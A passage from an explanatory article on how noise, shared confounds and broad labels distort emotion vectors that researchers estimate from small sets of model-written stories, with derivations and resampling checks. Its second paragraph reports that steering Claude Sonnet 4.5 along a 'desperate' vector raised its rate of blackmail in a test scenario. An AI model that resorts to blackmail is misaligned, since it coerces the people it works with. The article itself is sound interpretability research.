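# Noise and overinterpretation in emotion vectors estimated from small sets of text

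## How an emotion vector is computed from stories

An emotion vector is a direction in a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers estimate the vector from texts about one emotion and name it after that emotion. Most of the texts are short stories, and most were written by a language model. To get an "afraid" vector, researchers run stories about frightened characters through the model, average the activations, and subtract the average for another set of stories. They can then use the vector to score new text for fear, or add it to the model's activations to see how the output changes.

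The best-known vectors of this kind come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) computed 171 of them for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that adding the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test scenario. Their claims are about how a model represents the concept of an emotion. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), states that none of the results show whether a model feels anything.

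A vector labeled "afraid" may still depend a good deal on things other than fear, such as the particular stories used, their writers' habits, or a broader quality like unpleasantness.

### Activations and directions

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, and its length varies by model. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeats much of Anthropic's procedure on Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers and activations of 4,608 numbers each. A story of 150 tokens therefore produces 6,900 activations in this model.

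Each layer adds its result to the list of numbers it receives. The running total is called the residual stream, an idea that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. When researchers record activations for an emotion vector, they usually record the residual stream at a chosen depth.

A list of 4,608 numbers marks a point in a space of 4,608 dimensions, just as a pair of numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper. Much research on the internals of language models relies on the linear representation hypothesis. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the idea that models encode concepts people can interpret, such as truthfulness, as directions in this space. If fear has such a direction, stories about fear should lie further along it than other stories.

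The simplest way to look for the direction is a difference in means. Researchers first average the activations over the tokens of each story, so that every story becomes a single point. Then they average over stories:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} y_j$$

Here each $x_i$ is the point for one of the $n$ stories about the emotion, and each $y_j$ is the point for one of the $m$ stories in the comparison set. The vector $v$ runs from the centre of the comparison points to the centre of the emotion points.

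### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Three "afraid" stories have activations (4, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 5), and three "calm" stories have activations (1, 2), (2, 4) and (0, 3). The means are (3, 3) and (1, 3). The "afraid" vector is the difference in means, (2, 0), which points along the first axis.

To score a new text, a researcher measures how far its activation extends along the vector. The researcher multiplies the matching coordinates, adds the products and divides by the vector's length to get this projection score. If the vector is (2, 0), a text with activation (3, 4) scores (3×2 + 4×0)/2 = 3. The average "afraid" story also scores 3 and the average "calm" story scores 1, so the text looks fearful.

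Replacing the story at (3, 5) with another "afraid" story at (3, −1) lowers the "afraid" average to (3, 1) and changes the difference in means to (2, −2). The vector turns by 45 degrees, even though five of the six stories are the same. On the new vector, the new text at (3, 4) scores about −0.7, which moves it to the calm side of the midpoint between the average "afraid" story, at 1.4, and the average "calm" story, at −1.4.

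Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how closely two vectors agree. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For (2, 0) and (2, −2) it is 4/(2 × 2.83), or about 0.71. Some studies also use it to score texts. Scherbakov and colleagues, for example, take the cosine between a token's activation and the emotion vector, so the activation's length doesn't affect the score.

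Each of the two vectors sorts its own six stories equally well. Each set of stories gives nine pairs of one "afraid" and one "calm" story, and with both vectors the "afraid" story scores higher in eight pairs and ties in the ninth. Sorting the stories well therefore does not determine a vector's direction.

Three stories per emotion is an extreme case. The replacement story was 6 units below the old one and made up a third of the average, so it lowered the average by 2. With 1,200 stories, the same swap would lower the average by 0.005 and turn the vector by about a seventh of a degree.

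### The recipe for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues started with 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless", and 100 topics. Most of the topics were domestic or professional situations, such as a neighbour wanting to install a fence, a tenant receiving an eviction notice, or a chef getting a harsh review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 stories of roughly a paragraph each for every combination of topic and emotion, which gave 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all.

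Every emotion gets the same hundred topics, so subject matter contributes about equally to each average and the subtraction should remove most of it. It can't remove all of it, because the events in a story change to suit the emotion even when the topic is the same. One topic is a hidden letter in a used book, and in a sample story for "afraid" the letter hints at a murder. In another, a character learns that someone else has already patented their invention, and in the story for "happy" they welcome the news as an excuse to go fishing.

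The prompt forbade the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. Without that rule, the vector might have captured little more than the presence of the word "afraid". The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions, about 0.15% of the corpus, and judged that the stories had the intended content, but they gave no pass rate. Hollowell had the same Claude model write a new corpus of the same size from the same prompt, then coded a sample of the same design. He found that 298 of 300 stories clearly depicted their emotion and that none used its own label. One of the two failures was a "perplexed" story that conveyed guilt instead. He was the only coder, but the labels look sound. Checking them doesn't show what else the stories have in common.

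Sofroniew and colleagues then ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer. They averaged over all tokens from the 50th onward, reasoning that the emotion should be apparent by then. These tokens are weighted equally, so a story's mentions of a fence and an eviction notice count towards the average along with its mention of shaking hands. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses the same cut-off and discards stories shorter than 60 tokens, which would leave very little to average. Most of the published results use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

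Then came the subtraction. The comparison set was the whole collection of emotional stories:

$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\mu_k$$

where $\mu_e$ is the average activation over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$. The emotion's own stories are part of the average on the right, but this only shortens the vector slightly. Its direction is exactly that of the difference between the emotion and the other 170. So the "afraid" vector captures what sets stories about fear apart from the average emotional story. Whatever all the stories share cancels, including the fact that they are stories and anything the model might compute for emotional text in general.

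The last step was neutral-text projection. The researchers had noticed that things unrelated to emotion could sometimes influence the scores. They generated dialogues between a person and an AI assistant under a prompt that banned all feeling, down to pleasantries such as "Great question!", and computed the principal components of the activations on them. These are the directions along which activations vary most, in descending order. The researchers kept as many components as it took to cover 50% of the variance, and removed from each emotion vector the part that lay along them:

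$$v_e' = v_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K}(v_e \cdot p_k)\,p_k$$

with $p_1$ to $p_K$ the components, each of length 1. In the two-dimensional example, if neutral text varied only along the second axis, this would turn (2, −2) back into (2, 0).

Sofroniew and colleagues also checked where in the source stories the finished vectors were active. Activation was usually highest in passages that express the emotion or let a reader infer it. They took this as evidence that the vectors primarily represent the emotion concept, but acknowledged that some confounds from the dataset probably remain.

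Other studies have used much smaller collections. *Reading Between The Lines*, a 2026 paper on simulated legal testimony, used 125 stories for each of 23 emotions, five on each of 25 topics. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, also from 2026, averaged over ten stories per emotion in one method and three passages in another. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used nine stories. Nine stories cannot cover a hundred topics, so a collection that small also loses much of the balance central to Anthropic's design.

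### Random error, systematic error and a wrong name

An emotion vector can mislead in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

Random error means that other stories, written to the same prompt by the same model, would have given a different vector, as in the swap of (3, 5) for (3, −1). Scherbakov and colleagues measured this error for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as honesty and deception, with up to 1,000 stories on each side of a pair. When they computed a vector twice from separate sets of eight stories per side, the two versions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model, which is an angle of more than 60 degrees. The eight-story vectors still classified new stories fairly well. In the median case, a new story for the concept outscored a new story for its opposite in 81 to 93% of story pairs. When they split the 1,000 stories per side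 into halves and computed a vector from each half, the cosine similarity rose to 0.994–0.995.

Using more stories therefore removes almost all random error. It is less clear from these figures how many stories an emotion vector needs, because the two designs differ. Scherbakov and colleagues contrasted each concept with an explicit opposite and had both stories in a pair written from the same setup, whereas Anthropic's recipe contrasts each emotion with 170 others, including several near-synonyms.

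Systematic error arises when the stories for an emotion share some property besides the emotion. If the writer of the original six stories gave every frightened character trembling hands, and this added 2 to the second coordinate of each "afraid" story, the difference in means would become (2, 2), again 45 degrees away from (2, 0). This time, three thousand more stories from the same writer would give (2, 2) again. Vectors computed from two halves of the collection would agree almost perfectly, but both would contain the same error.

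The sample stories that Sofroniew and colleagues published show what such a property could look like. Characters wipe their hands on their jeans in stories for "desperate", "nervous" and "guilty". In four of the five samples for "surprised", someone's jaw goes slack or mouth falls open, and the word "steady" appears in three of the five for "calm". Five stories out of 1,200 are too few to tell how common these gestures are in the corpus, but the prompt makes them likely, since it forbids naming the emotion and lists body language among the permitted ways to convey it. Subtracting the average over all emotions removes the effect of a gesture that is equally common in all of them, but not of one that clusters in a few. It is also debatable whether a slack jaw is a confound or part of what the model has learned about surprise. The distinction could matter for monitoring a chat assistant, which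 has no body to make such gestures.

A vector has the wrong name when it is stable and free of stray properties but encodes something broader than its label, or something else altogether. Suppose three "angry" stories in the toy example also averaged (3, 3). Then "angry" minus "calm" would be (2, 0), the same as "afraid" minus "calm". The vector would separate agitated, unpleasant stories from calm ones, and "afraid" would be only one possible name for it. A researcher could not discover this from the "afraid" and "calm" stories alone.

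Anthropic's comparison with all the other emotions guards against the crudest version of the problem, but similar emotions still have similar vectors. In Hollowell's replication, the vector for "afraid" has a cosine similarity of 0.987 with the vector for "scared" and 0.933 with the vector for "terrified". The "afraid" vector therefore can't support a claim about being afraid as opposed to being scared, though the similarity isn't a defect in itself, since near-synonyms should have similar vectors.

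The "surprised" vector for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is harder to interpret. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it spiked when a user asked about an attached contract and the model's reasoning got to the fact that no file was there. They suggest that the vector may respond broadly to situations in which an assumption fails. It might represent surprise, or it might help the model detect mismatches, which it also needs to do in unemotional work such as finding errors in a spreadsheet. Telling the two apart would require texts in which an expectation fails but nobody is surprised.

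## Statistical theory: why an average over few stories is noisy

Using more stories reduces the random error in an emotion vector but not its other faults, and textbook statistics gives the rate at which that error shrinks. The simplest derivation treats stories as independent draws. Real stories usually fall into clusters of similar ones, so the derivation tends to underestimate the error unless it is corrected for that dependence.

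### The error of an average

Suppose first that researchers know the comparison mean exactly and measure every activation from that point. The mean over all the stories that the writer could have produced about the emotion is then the true emotion vector, $v$. "True" only means the value that an endless supply of stories from the same writer and prompt would give. Each actual story lies somewhere around it:

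$$x_i = v + e_i$$

The error $e_i$ contains whatever sets story $i$ apart from the average story, such as its plot, characters and phrasing. The errors average to zero over all possible stories. The diagonal entries of their covariance matrix, $S$, are the variances of each coordinate from story to story, and the other entries measure how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The sum of the variances, the trace of $S$, is the expected squared length of a single story's error.

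The average of $n$ stories equals $v$ plus the average error $\bar e$, whose squared length is

$$|\bar e|^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_i\cdot e_j$$

Most of these $n^2$ products combine the errors of two different stories, and for independent stories such products average zero. The other $n$ products combine a story's error with itself, and each has the expected value $\mathrm{tr}(S)$. So

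$$E|\bar e|^2 = \frac{n\,\mathrm{tr}(S)}{n^2} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{n}$$

Doubling the number of stories halves the squared error. Halving the length of the error takes four times as many stories.

In the two-dimensional example, the "afraid" stories at (4, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 5) have squared distances of 5, 1 and 4 from their mean. Dividing the total by two rather than three, to correct for measuring from the sample's own mean, gives 5 as an estimate of the trace. The expected squared error of the average is therefore 5/3, so an average of three such stories is typically about 1.3 units from the true mean, while the "afraid" vector was 2 units long.

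Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved the same rule for the comparison examples in a difference in means and tested it. They kept the concept examples fixed, drew between 10 and 300 comparison examples at random, and computed 50 vectors at each sample size. In image, tabular and text models, the variance of the vectors fell roughly as one over the number of comparison examples.

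In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings, the variance of one statistic stayed roughly constant as the vectors became more precise. This statistic was the share of inputs on which a small step along the vector would make a given classification more likely. They attribute the persistent variance largely to inputs near the borderline that flip from one side to the other. A researcher who reports what share of a chatbot's replies score above zero for fear could have the same problem, even with a precise vector.

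### From error to angle

Researchers mostly care about a vector's direction, and for that the error matters only in proportion to the vector's length. Let

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{|v|^2}$$

be the squared error of one story relative to the squared length of the true vector. The cosine between the estimate and the true vector is

$$\cos(v+\bar e,\,v) = \frac{|v|^2 + \bar e\cdot v}{|v|\sqrt{|v|^2 + 2\,\bar e\cdot v + |\bar e|^2}}$$

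Two approximations simplify this. In a space of thousands of dimensions, an error with no preferred direction lies almost at right angles to $v$, so $\bar e\cdot v$ is close to zero. For two random vectors with $d$ independent coordinates, *Axis Tour* (2024), a paper on word embeddings, gives a cosine that averages zero with a variance of $1/d$. With 4,608 coordinates, a typical value is 0.015. The squared length $|\bar e|^2$ also stays close to its expected value, $\mathrm{tr}(S)/n$. Then

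$$\cos(\text{estimate},\,v) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r/n}}$$

For two estimates from independent sets of stories, the product in the numerator is again about $|v|^2$, because the two errors are almost at right angles to each other as well. But now both lengths in the denominator include noise:

$$\cos(\text{estimate}_1,\,\text{estimate}_2) \approx \frac{|v|^2}{|v|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(S)/n} = \frac{1}{1 + r/n}$$

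This is the square of the previous expression, so two noisy vectors agree with each other less well than either agrees with the truth. For an illustrative $r$ of 36, the formulas give:

| Stories | Cosine with the true vector | Cosine between two independent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 36 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

When the number of stories equals $r$, the error in the estimated vector is as long as the true vector. For two independent estimates to have a cosine similarity of 0.9, each needs $9r$ stories, here 324. A similarity of 0.99 takes $99r$ stories each, or about 3,600.

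### Two averages instead of one

In practice the comparison mean is also an average over a sample, with its own error. If the two samples are independent and the comparison set has $m$ stories with covariance $S_y$, the squared errors add:

$$E|\text{error}|^2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S_x)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S_y)}{m}$$

*SMI* (2026), a paper on representing medical concepts, derives this for noise that is equally strong in every direction. If both sides have the same number of stories and a similar spread, the noise doubles, and so does $r$. A larger comparison set shrinks only the second term. Wenkmann and Garreau advise using as many comparison examples as the budget allows, but if only nine stories represent the emotion, even a million comparison texts won't reduce the error from those nine.

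Anthropic's recipe comes close to the one-vector model. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes the general version of its subtraction as a common heuristic, in which researchers without matched counterexamples subtract the mean of the whole dataset. When that dataset covers 170 other emotions, each with as many stories as the target emotion, the comparison mean adds only about 0.6% to the squared error.

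Matched pairs, like those of Scherbakov and colleagues, depart from the model in the other direction. Any effect that the shared setup has on both activations cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so the contrast can have a smaller $r$ than one would expect from the spread of each set separately.

A high cosine between two estimates is informative only if they are differences, like $v$, rather than raw averages. All text shifts activations in some common directions, and this shared part can be much larger than the part due to an emotion. Two raw averages can therefore have a cosine near 1 whatever emotions the stories are about.

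Vectors that subtract the same comparison mean all share its error. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) derives the cosine between two differences that share one noisy endpoint, which is 0.5 when all three points are equally noisy. So if the comparison set is as small as each emotion's set, two vectors of pure noise will still look moderately similar. When the comparison mean is taken over 171 emotions, the effect is below 0.01. The clean-up step can also introduce a shared error. Van der Ben and colleagues estimated their neutral components once per layer from 40 texts and projected them out of all 171 vectors, so any error in those components affects every vector.

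### Values of r implied by experiments

Solved for $r$, the formula for two independent estimates gives $r = n(1/c - 1)$, where $c$ is their cosine. Scherbakov and colleagues' vectors from eight stories per side had cosines of 0.39 to 0.47, which imply an $r$ between 9 and 13. Their vectors from 128 stories per side had cosines of 0.91 to 0.93, which imply an $r$ between 10 and 13. The values of $r$ are nearly the same although the sample sizes differ by a factor of sixteen, which is good evidence that the formula describes these vectors.

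The prediction fits less well at 500 stories per side. For an $r$ of 9 to 13, the predicted cosine is about 0.98, or an angle of 11 to 13 degrees. Scherbakov and colleagues found 0.994 to 0.995, or about 6 degrees. Their corpus covers five languages, ten genres and two writer models in equal numbers. If each half kept those proportions, differences between languages or genres would not affect the comparison as they do with a random sample of eight stories.

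Work on other behaviours suggests values of the same order. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used prompts that end in an answer matching or contradicting some behaviour or personality trait, with 500 pairs for each of 36 datasets. For most datasets, a vector from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from all 500, and 150 pairs raised this above 0.95. The subsets came out of the same 500 pairs, so they share part of its error. With the overlap taken into account, the expected cosine is

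$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r/500}{1 + r/n}}$$

and Braun's thresholds imply an $r$ below about 31 and 24. Treating the 500-pair vector as the truth would have given 23 and 16.

Even for one concept, $r$ can vary a great deal. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, contrasted pleased with annoyed messages in three languages and four models. They computed a vector from each of two groups of about 30 pairs, using the activation at the last token, and compared the two vectors. The cosines ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 for English and from 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. If the formula holds, $r$ is between 4 and 11 for English and between 45 and 267 for Yoruba. The study does not establish why the languages differ.

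A vector can sort texts well even when $r$ is large. Take $r = 36$ again, with noise spread evenly over 1,000 directions, so that the standard deviation along any one direction is 0.19 times the length of $v$. A vector from nine stories is about 63 degrees from $v$, but the average emotion story still scores higher along it than the average comparison story, by 0.45 times the length of $v$, or 2.4 standard deviations. If the noise is bell-shaped, the emotion story scores higher in about 95% of pairs. The vector still sorts well because the error moved it mostly into directions in which new stories hardly vary.

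This explains how Scherbakov and colleagues' eight-story vectors could classify so well. Said and colleagues found a similar gap between vector agreement and classification accuracy, using separately trained classifiers. In one small Gemma model, agreement between the Yoruba vectors was only 0.10, but the classifier labelled 62.5% of held-out messages correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

### When one direction dominates the noise

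Both approximations behind the cosine formulas need noise that lies in many directions. A measure of how many comes from the variance of the squared error. *An F-Type Normal-Reference Calibration for High-Dimensional Covariance Testing* (2026) gives it as

$$\mathrm{Var}(|\bar e|^2) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(S^2)}{n^2} + \frac{\kappa}{n^3}$$

where $\kappa$ is zero for bell-shaped noise and grows when a few errors are extremely long. Leaving $\kappa$ aside, the standard deviation of the squared error divided by its mean is $\sqrt{2/d_{\text{eff}}}$, with

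$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)^2}{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)}$$

This is the effective dimension of the noise. It equals $d$ when $d$ directions have equal variance, and 1 when one direction has all the variance. If one direction has half the variance, the effective dimension is at most 4, however many directions share the other half. The squared error then varies from sample to sample by about 71% of its mean, compared with 2% for noise spread evenly over 4,608 directions. The typical cosine between two independent errors is about $1/\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}$, or 0.5, so they are no longer nearly perpendicular.

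As an extreme example, let $v$ have length 1, and let every estimate be off by 2 units along a fixed direction at right angles to $v$, forwards or backwards with equal probability. Here $r/n = 4$, so the formula gives a cosine of 0.2 between estimates. Two estimates that err the same way are identical and have a cosine of 1, while two that err in opposite ways have a cosine of −0.6. The average is 0.2, but no pair has that value. A researcher who compares only two samples could get a cosine of 1 and conclude that the vector is perfectly stable.

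The same swing distorts comparisons between emotions. Suppose the true vectors for "afraid" and "proud" were at right angles, and each estimate had an error of 2 units along the common direction. The cosine between the estimates would be 0.8 if the errors pointed the same way and −0.8 if they pointed in opposite directions. Unrelated emotions would look like near-synonyms or opposites, depending on which stories were sampled. Researchers have found a dominant component of this sort in one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

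A few examples can also dominate an average, and $\kappa$ matters for this reason. If one difference vector out of nine is ten times as long as each of the others, it makes up more than half of the total length. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports such outliers in Google's Gemma 3 27B and scales every difference vector to length 1 before averaging. This improved steering for 12 of 20 concepts, and no concept lost more than one point. The concept that gained most had a few difference vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.3 70B, where lengths vary less, the spread of lengths did not predict where rescaling would help.

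### Stories about the same topic

Two "afraid" stories about an eviction notice probably have more in common than two "afraid" stories on different topics. Their errors are then correlated, and the products $e_i\cdot e_j$ no longer average zero. Let $\rho$ be the intraclass correlation, the share of $\mathrm{tr}(S)$ that stories on the same topic have in common. For $m$ stories on each of $T$ topics, the sum contains $Tm$ products of a story with itself, worth $\mathrm{tr}(S)$ each, and $Tm(m-1)$ products of two stories on one topic, worth $\rho\,\mathrm{tr}(S)$ each. Dividing by $(Tm)^2$ gives

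$$E|\bar e|^2 = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{Tm}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. With Anthropic's 12 stories per topic and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the design effect is $1 + 11\times 0.3 = 4.3$, so an average over 1,200 stories is about as precise as an average over 279 independent stories.

More stories on the same hundred topics would add little, because the full set could never be more informative than $100/0.3$, or about 333, independent stories. New topics help much more. With the same assumed correlation, the 125 stories per emotion in *Reading Between The Lines*, five on each of 25 topics, are as informative as about 57 independent stories. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) applies Anthropic's recipe to static word vectors, using 41 to 91 stories for each emotion. Each of an emotion's stories has a different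 topic, so shared topics don't reduce the effective number of stories. Sixty such stories would be as informative as 258 stories with 12 on each topic.

The tokens within a story form a cluster too. A story's activation is itself an average over $L$ tokens, and its covariance has the form

$$S = B + \frac{W}{L}$$

if the deviations of single tokens are independent. $B$ is the variation between stories and $W$ the variation between tokens within a story. Longer stories shrink only the second part. Nine stories of a hundred tokens provide 900 activations but only nine plots, and with endless tokens the error would still be $\mathrm{tr}(B)/9$.

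Averaging over tokens can make a vector less stable. In all four models, Said and colleagues' English vectors agreed better when they came from the last token alone than when they came from an average over the whole message. The average includes tokens at which the model has little information about the feeling, so averaging can shorten $v$ as well as the error.

Using the same topics for every emotion removes part of the error. A story's error can be split into an effect of the topic that is the same for all emotions, an effect of the topic on this particular emotion, and the rest. When the topics match, the subtraction cancels the shared effect exactly.

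Suppose the common effect makes up 20% of the variance, the effect specific to topic and emotion 10%, and the individual story 70%. This again gives a correlation of 0.3. If every emotion had its own topics, the squared error would be $0.3/100 + 0.7/1200$, or 0.0036 times the trace. With shared topics it is $0.1/100 + 0.7/1200$, or 0.0016 times the trace, which is about what 630 independent stories would give.

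### Why similar emotions are harder to separate

Claims about a specific emotion often depend on the difference between two similar vectors. In Hollowell's replication, "compassionate" and "sympathetic" have a cosine of 0.950. For two vectors $u$ and $w$ of length 1 with that cosine,

$$|u - w|^2 = 1 + 1 - 2\times 0.95 = 0.1$$

The squared length of the difference is a tenth of that of either vector, while the noise doubles because both averages have errors. The ratio $r$ is therefore 20 times as large for the difference as for one vector, and estimating the difference equally reliably takes about 20 times as many stories for each emotion. For a cosine of $c$, the factor is $1/(1-c)$, which is about 43 for "joyful" and "happy" (cosine 0.977) and 77 for "afraid" and "scared" (cosine 0.987).

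If $r$ is 36 for one vector, it is 720 for the difference between "compassionate" and "sympathetic". The estimated difference would then have a cosine of 0.79 with the true one if there were 1,200 independent stories per emotion, but only 0.11 if there were nine. So a small corpus may be enough to tell fearful stories from calm ones but still provide almost no information about how fear differs from the most similar emotions.

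These cosines between emotions are estimates too, and independent noise lowers them. Even if the true vectors for "afraid" and "scared" were identical, their estimates would have an average cosine of only $1/(1 + r/n)$. Hollowell had 1,200 stories for each emotion, so if the two errors are independent, a cosine of 0.987 means that $r$, including the effect of clustering, is at most about 16. We can't tell from the cosine alone whether the estimates are nearly free of noise and the true vectors differ slightly, or the true vectors are identical and the whole difference is noise.

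### What the formulas leave open

Theory gives the form of these relations, but $r$ and the intraclass correlation have to be estimated from the stories themselves, for instance by resampling whole topics. The values of $r$ implied by the experiments range from 4 to 267, so a researcher who borrows one from another model, layer or corpus could be wrong by a factor of ten. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, Anthropic's 1,200 stories would be equivalent to 571 independent ones, and with 0.5 they would be equivalent to 185.

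Nor does anything in the formulas distinguish an emotion from a property that all its stories share. Let $b$ be the shift from such a confound, at right angles to $v$, and let $\beta = |b|^2/|v|^2$. The cosine with the true direction becomes $1/\sqrt{1 + \beta + r/n}$, which can't rise above $1/\sqrt{1+\beta}$ however many stories there are. The agreement between two independent estimates becomes

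$$\frac{1 + \beta}{1 + \beta + r/n}$$

and this increases with $\beta$. With $r = 36$ and nine stories, a confound as long as the emotion vector raises the agreement from 0.20 to 0.33. The vector looks more reliable because part of it is wrong.

The word "noise" can blur this distinction. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for irrelevant features that a dataset brings into a concept vector, a description that covers both random errors and confounds.

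Whether a writer's habits count as random error or as a confound depends on which stories the vector should represent. If one model writes 1,200 stories about fear, they are a large sample of that model's stories about fear, but only a single cluster in a sample of how writers in general depict it. If the model's habits in depicting fear gave any two of its stories a correlation of just 0.1, all 1,200 would provide about as much information about writers in general as ten stories by ten different writers.

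Said and colleagues found a supposed sentiment vector that was highly reproducible but measured message length. They chose the layer at which vectors from different topics agreed best. For Yoruba in AfroLlama, a model for African languages, with activations averaged over tokens, the agreement at that layer was 0.943. They had also computed a direction that separates long messages from short ones, and its cosine with the sentiment vector at the same layer was 0.997 in absolute value.

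## Resampling: measuring how much a vector depends on its stories

Researchers can estimate $r$, the variance of a single story relative to the squared length of the true emotion vector, from the stories they already have. They split the collection or resample it, compute the vector again and measure how much it changes. This takes little computation because the model processes each story only once. Researchers can store one average per story and use those averages to recompute the vector thousands of times.

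### Splitting the stories in half

The most direct measure is the split-half cosine:

1. Divide the topics at random into two equal groups, so that all the stories on a topic fall in the same half.
2. Divide the comparison stories along the same lines.
3. Compute a complete emotion vector from each half, including any neutral-text projection.
4. Take the cosine between the two vectors.
5. Repeat with several hundred random divisions, then average the cosines and look at their spread.

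Suppose a researcher has thirty independent "desperate" stories and a comparison mean precise enough to ignore. Vectors from 15 stories each have an average cosine of 0.40. That figure describes 15-story vectors, but the researcher will use the vector from all thirty. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict the reliability of a full test from the correlation between its halves, makes the adjustment. For a split-half cosine $s$,

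$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2s}{1+s} = \frac{0.80}{1.40} = 0.57$$

A vector estimated from thirty new stories written in the same way would have an expected cosine of 0.57 with the first vector. The expected cosine between either vector and the true one is the square root of 0.57, about 0.76, which corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees.

The same numbers give $r = 15\,(1/0.40 - 1) = 22.5$. A reliability of 0.9 takes $9r$ stories, which is about 203.

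That last figure is rough. A split-half cosine of 0.30 would have given 315 stories, and one of 0.50 would have given 135. Dividing the stories more times doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every division reuses the same thirty. It also helps to check the spread of the cosines. If they range from −0.2 to 0.9, one direction probably dominates the noise, and few pairs of vectors have a cosine near the average.

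Split halves can also help show whether the vectors for two similar emotions differ. Suppose two "panicked" vectors, each from 15 stories, have a cosine of 0.40 with each other, as the two "desperate" vectors do, and a cosine of 0.38 with the "desperate" vectors. Noise lowers all these cosines by the same factor, so the estimated cosine between the true vectors is 0.38/0.40, or 0.95. The researcher has some evidence for a vector that covers both emotions, but almost none for a difference between them.

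### What makes halves agree too well

Two halves can agree for reasons unrelated to how well the stories identify the emotion. The table gives three examples, all with an $r$ of 22.5.

| What the halves have in common | Split-half cosine | Reliability it implies | Actual reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same ten topics | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| The same 30-story comparison mean | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
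| A component present in all activations | 0.985 | 0.99 | 0.57 |

The first row assumes 120 "desperate" stories, 12 on each of ten topics. As in the earlier illustration, 10% of the variance is specific to the combination of topic and emotion, 70% is specific to the individual story, and the rest cancels in the subtraction. If each half gets six stories on every topic, both halves contain the same ten topic effects, which raise the cosine between them. If each half gets five different topics instead, the cosine falls to 0.58, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the correct reliability of 0.74.

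The second row uses thirty "desperate" stories and thirty comparison stories that vary just as much. Splitting the comparison stories too would lower the cosine to 0.25, which gives the correct reliability of 0.40.

The third row shows the result when a researcher forgets the subtraction and all activations share a component that is perpendicular to the emotion vector and ten times as long. Even the raw averages for two unrelated emotions would then have an agreement of 0.976.

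Samples can also overlap. For two random samples of $n$ stories from a pool of $N$, the expected cosine is

$$\frac{1 + r/N}{1 + r/n}$$

which reaches 1 when both samples use the whole pool, whatever $r$ is. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler components. Its authors drew examples twice from fixed pools and got cosines of 0.90 and 0.97 for two behaviours in Gemma 2 2B. How much of that is stability depends on how many examples the two draws had in common.

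### Redrawing whole topics

Splitting halves the sample. The bootstrap keeps it at full size by drawing with replacement, and drawing topics instead of single stories preserves the similarity among stories on one topic:

1. From the $T$ topics in the corpus, draw $T$ at random with replacement. Some topics will appear more than once and about a third not at all.
2. Take all the stories on each drawn topic, for the emotion and for the comparison set, and compute the vector again.
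3. Repeat about a thousand times and average the squared distance between the new vectors and the original, $\hat v$. Call this average $D$.
4. Estimate the reliability as $1 - D/|\hat v|^2$.

The last step works because noise lengthens a vector. On average, $|\hat v|^2$ equals the squared length of the true vector plus the squared error, and $D$ estimates the squared error. If each of the thirty "desperate" stories is treated as its own topic, $|\hat v|^2$ is 1.75 times the squared length of the true vector and $D$ is 0.75 times that squared length, so the reliability is again 0.57. With few topics, $D$ is slightly too small. Multiplying it by $T/(T-1)$ corrects this, and for nine topics that raises $D$ by 12.5%.

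It is tempting to report the cosine between the redrawn vectors and the original instead, but this flatters the vector. Its expected value for a difference in means is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + r/n}{1 + 2r/n}}$$

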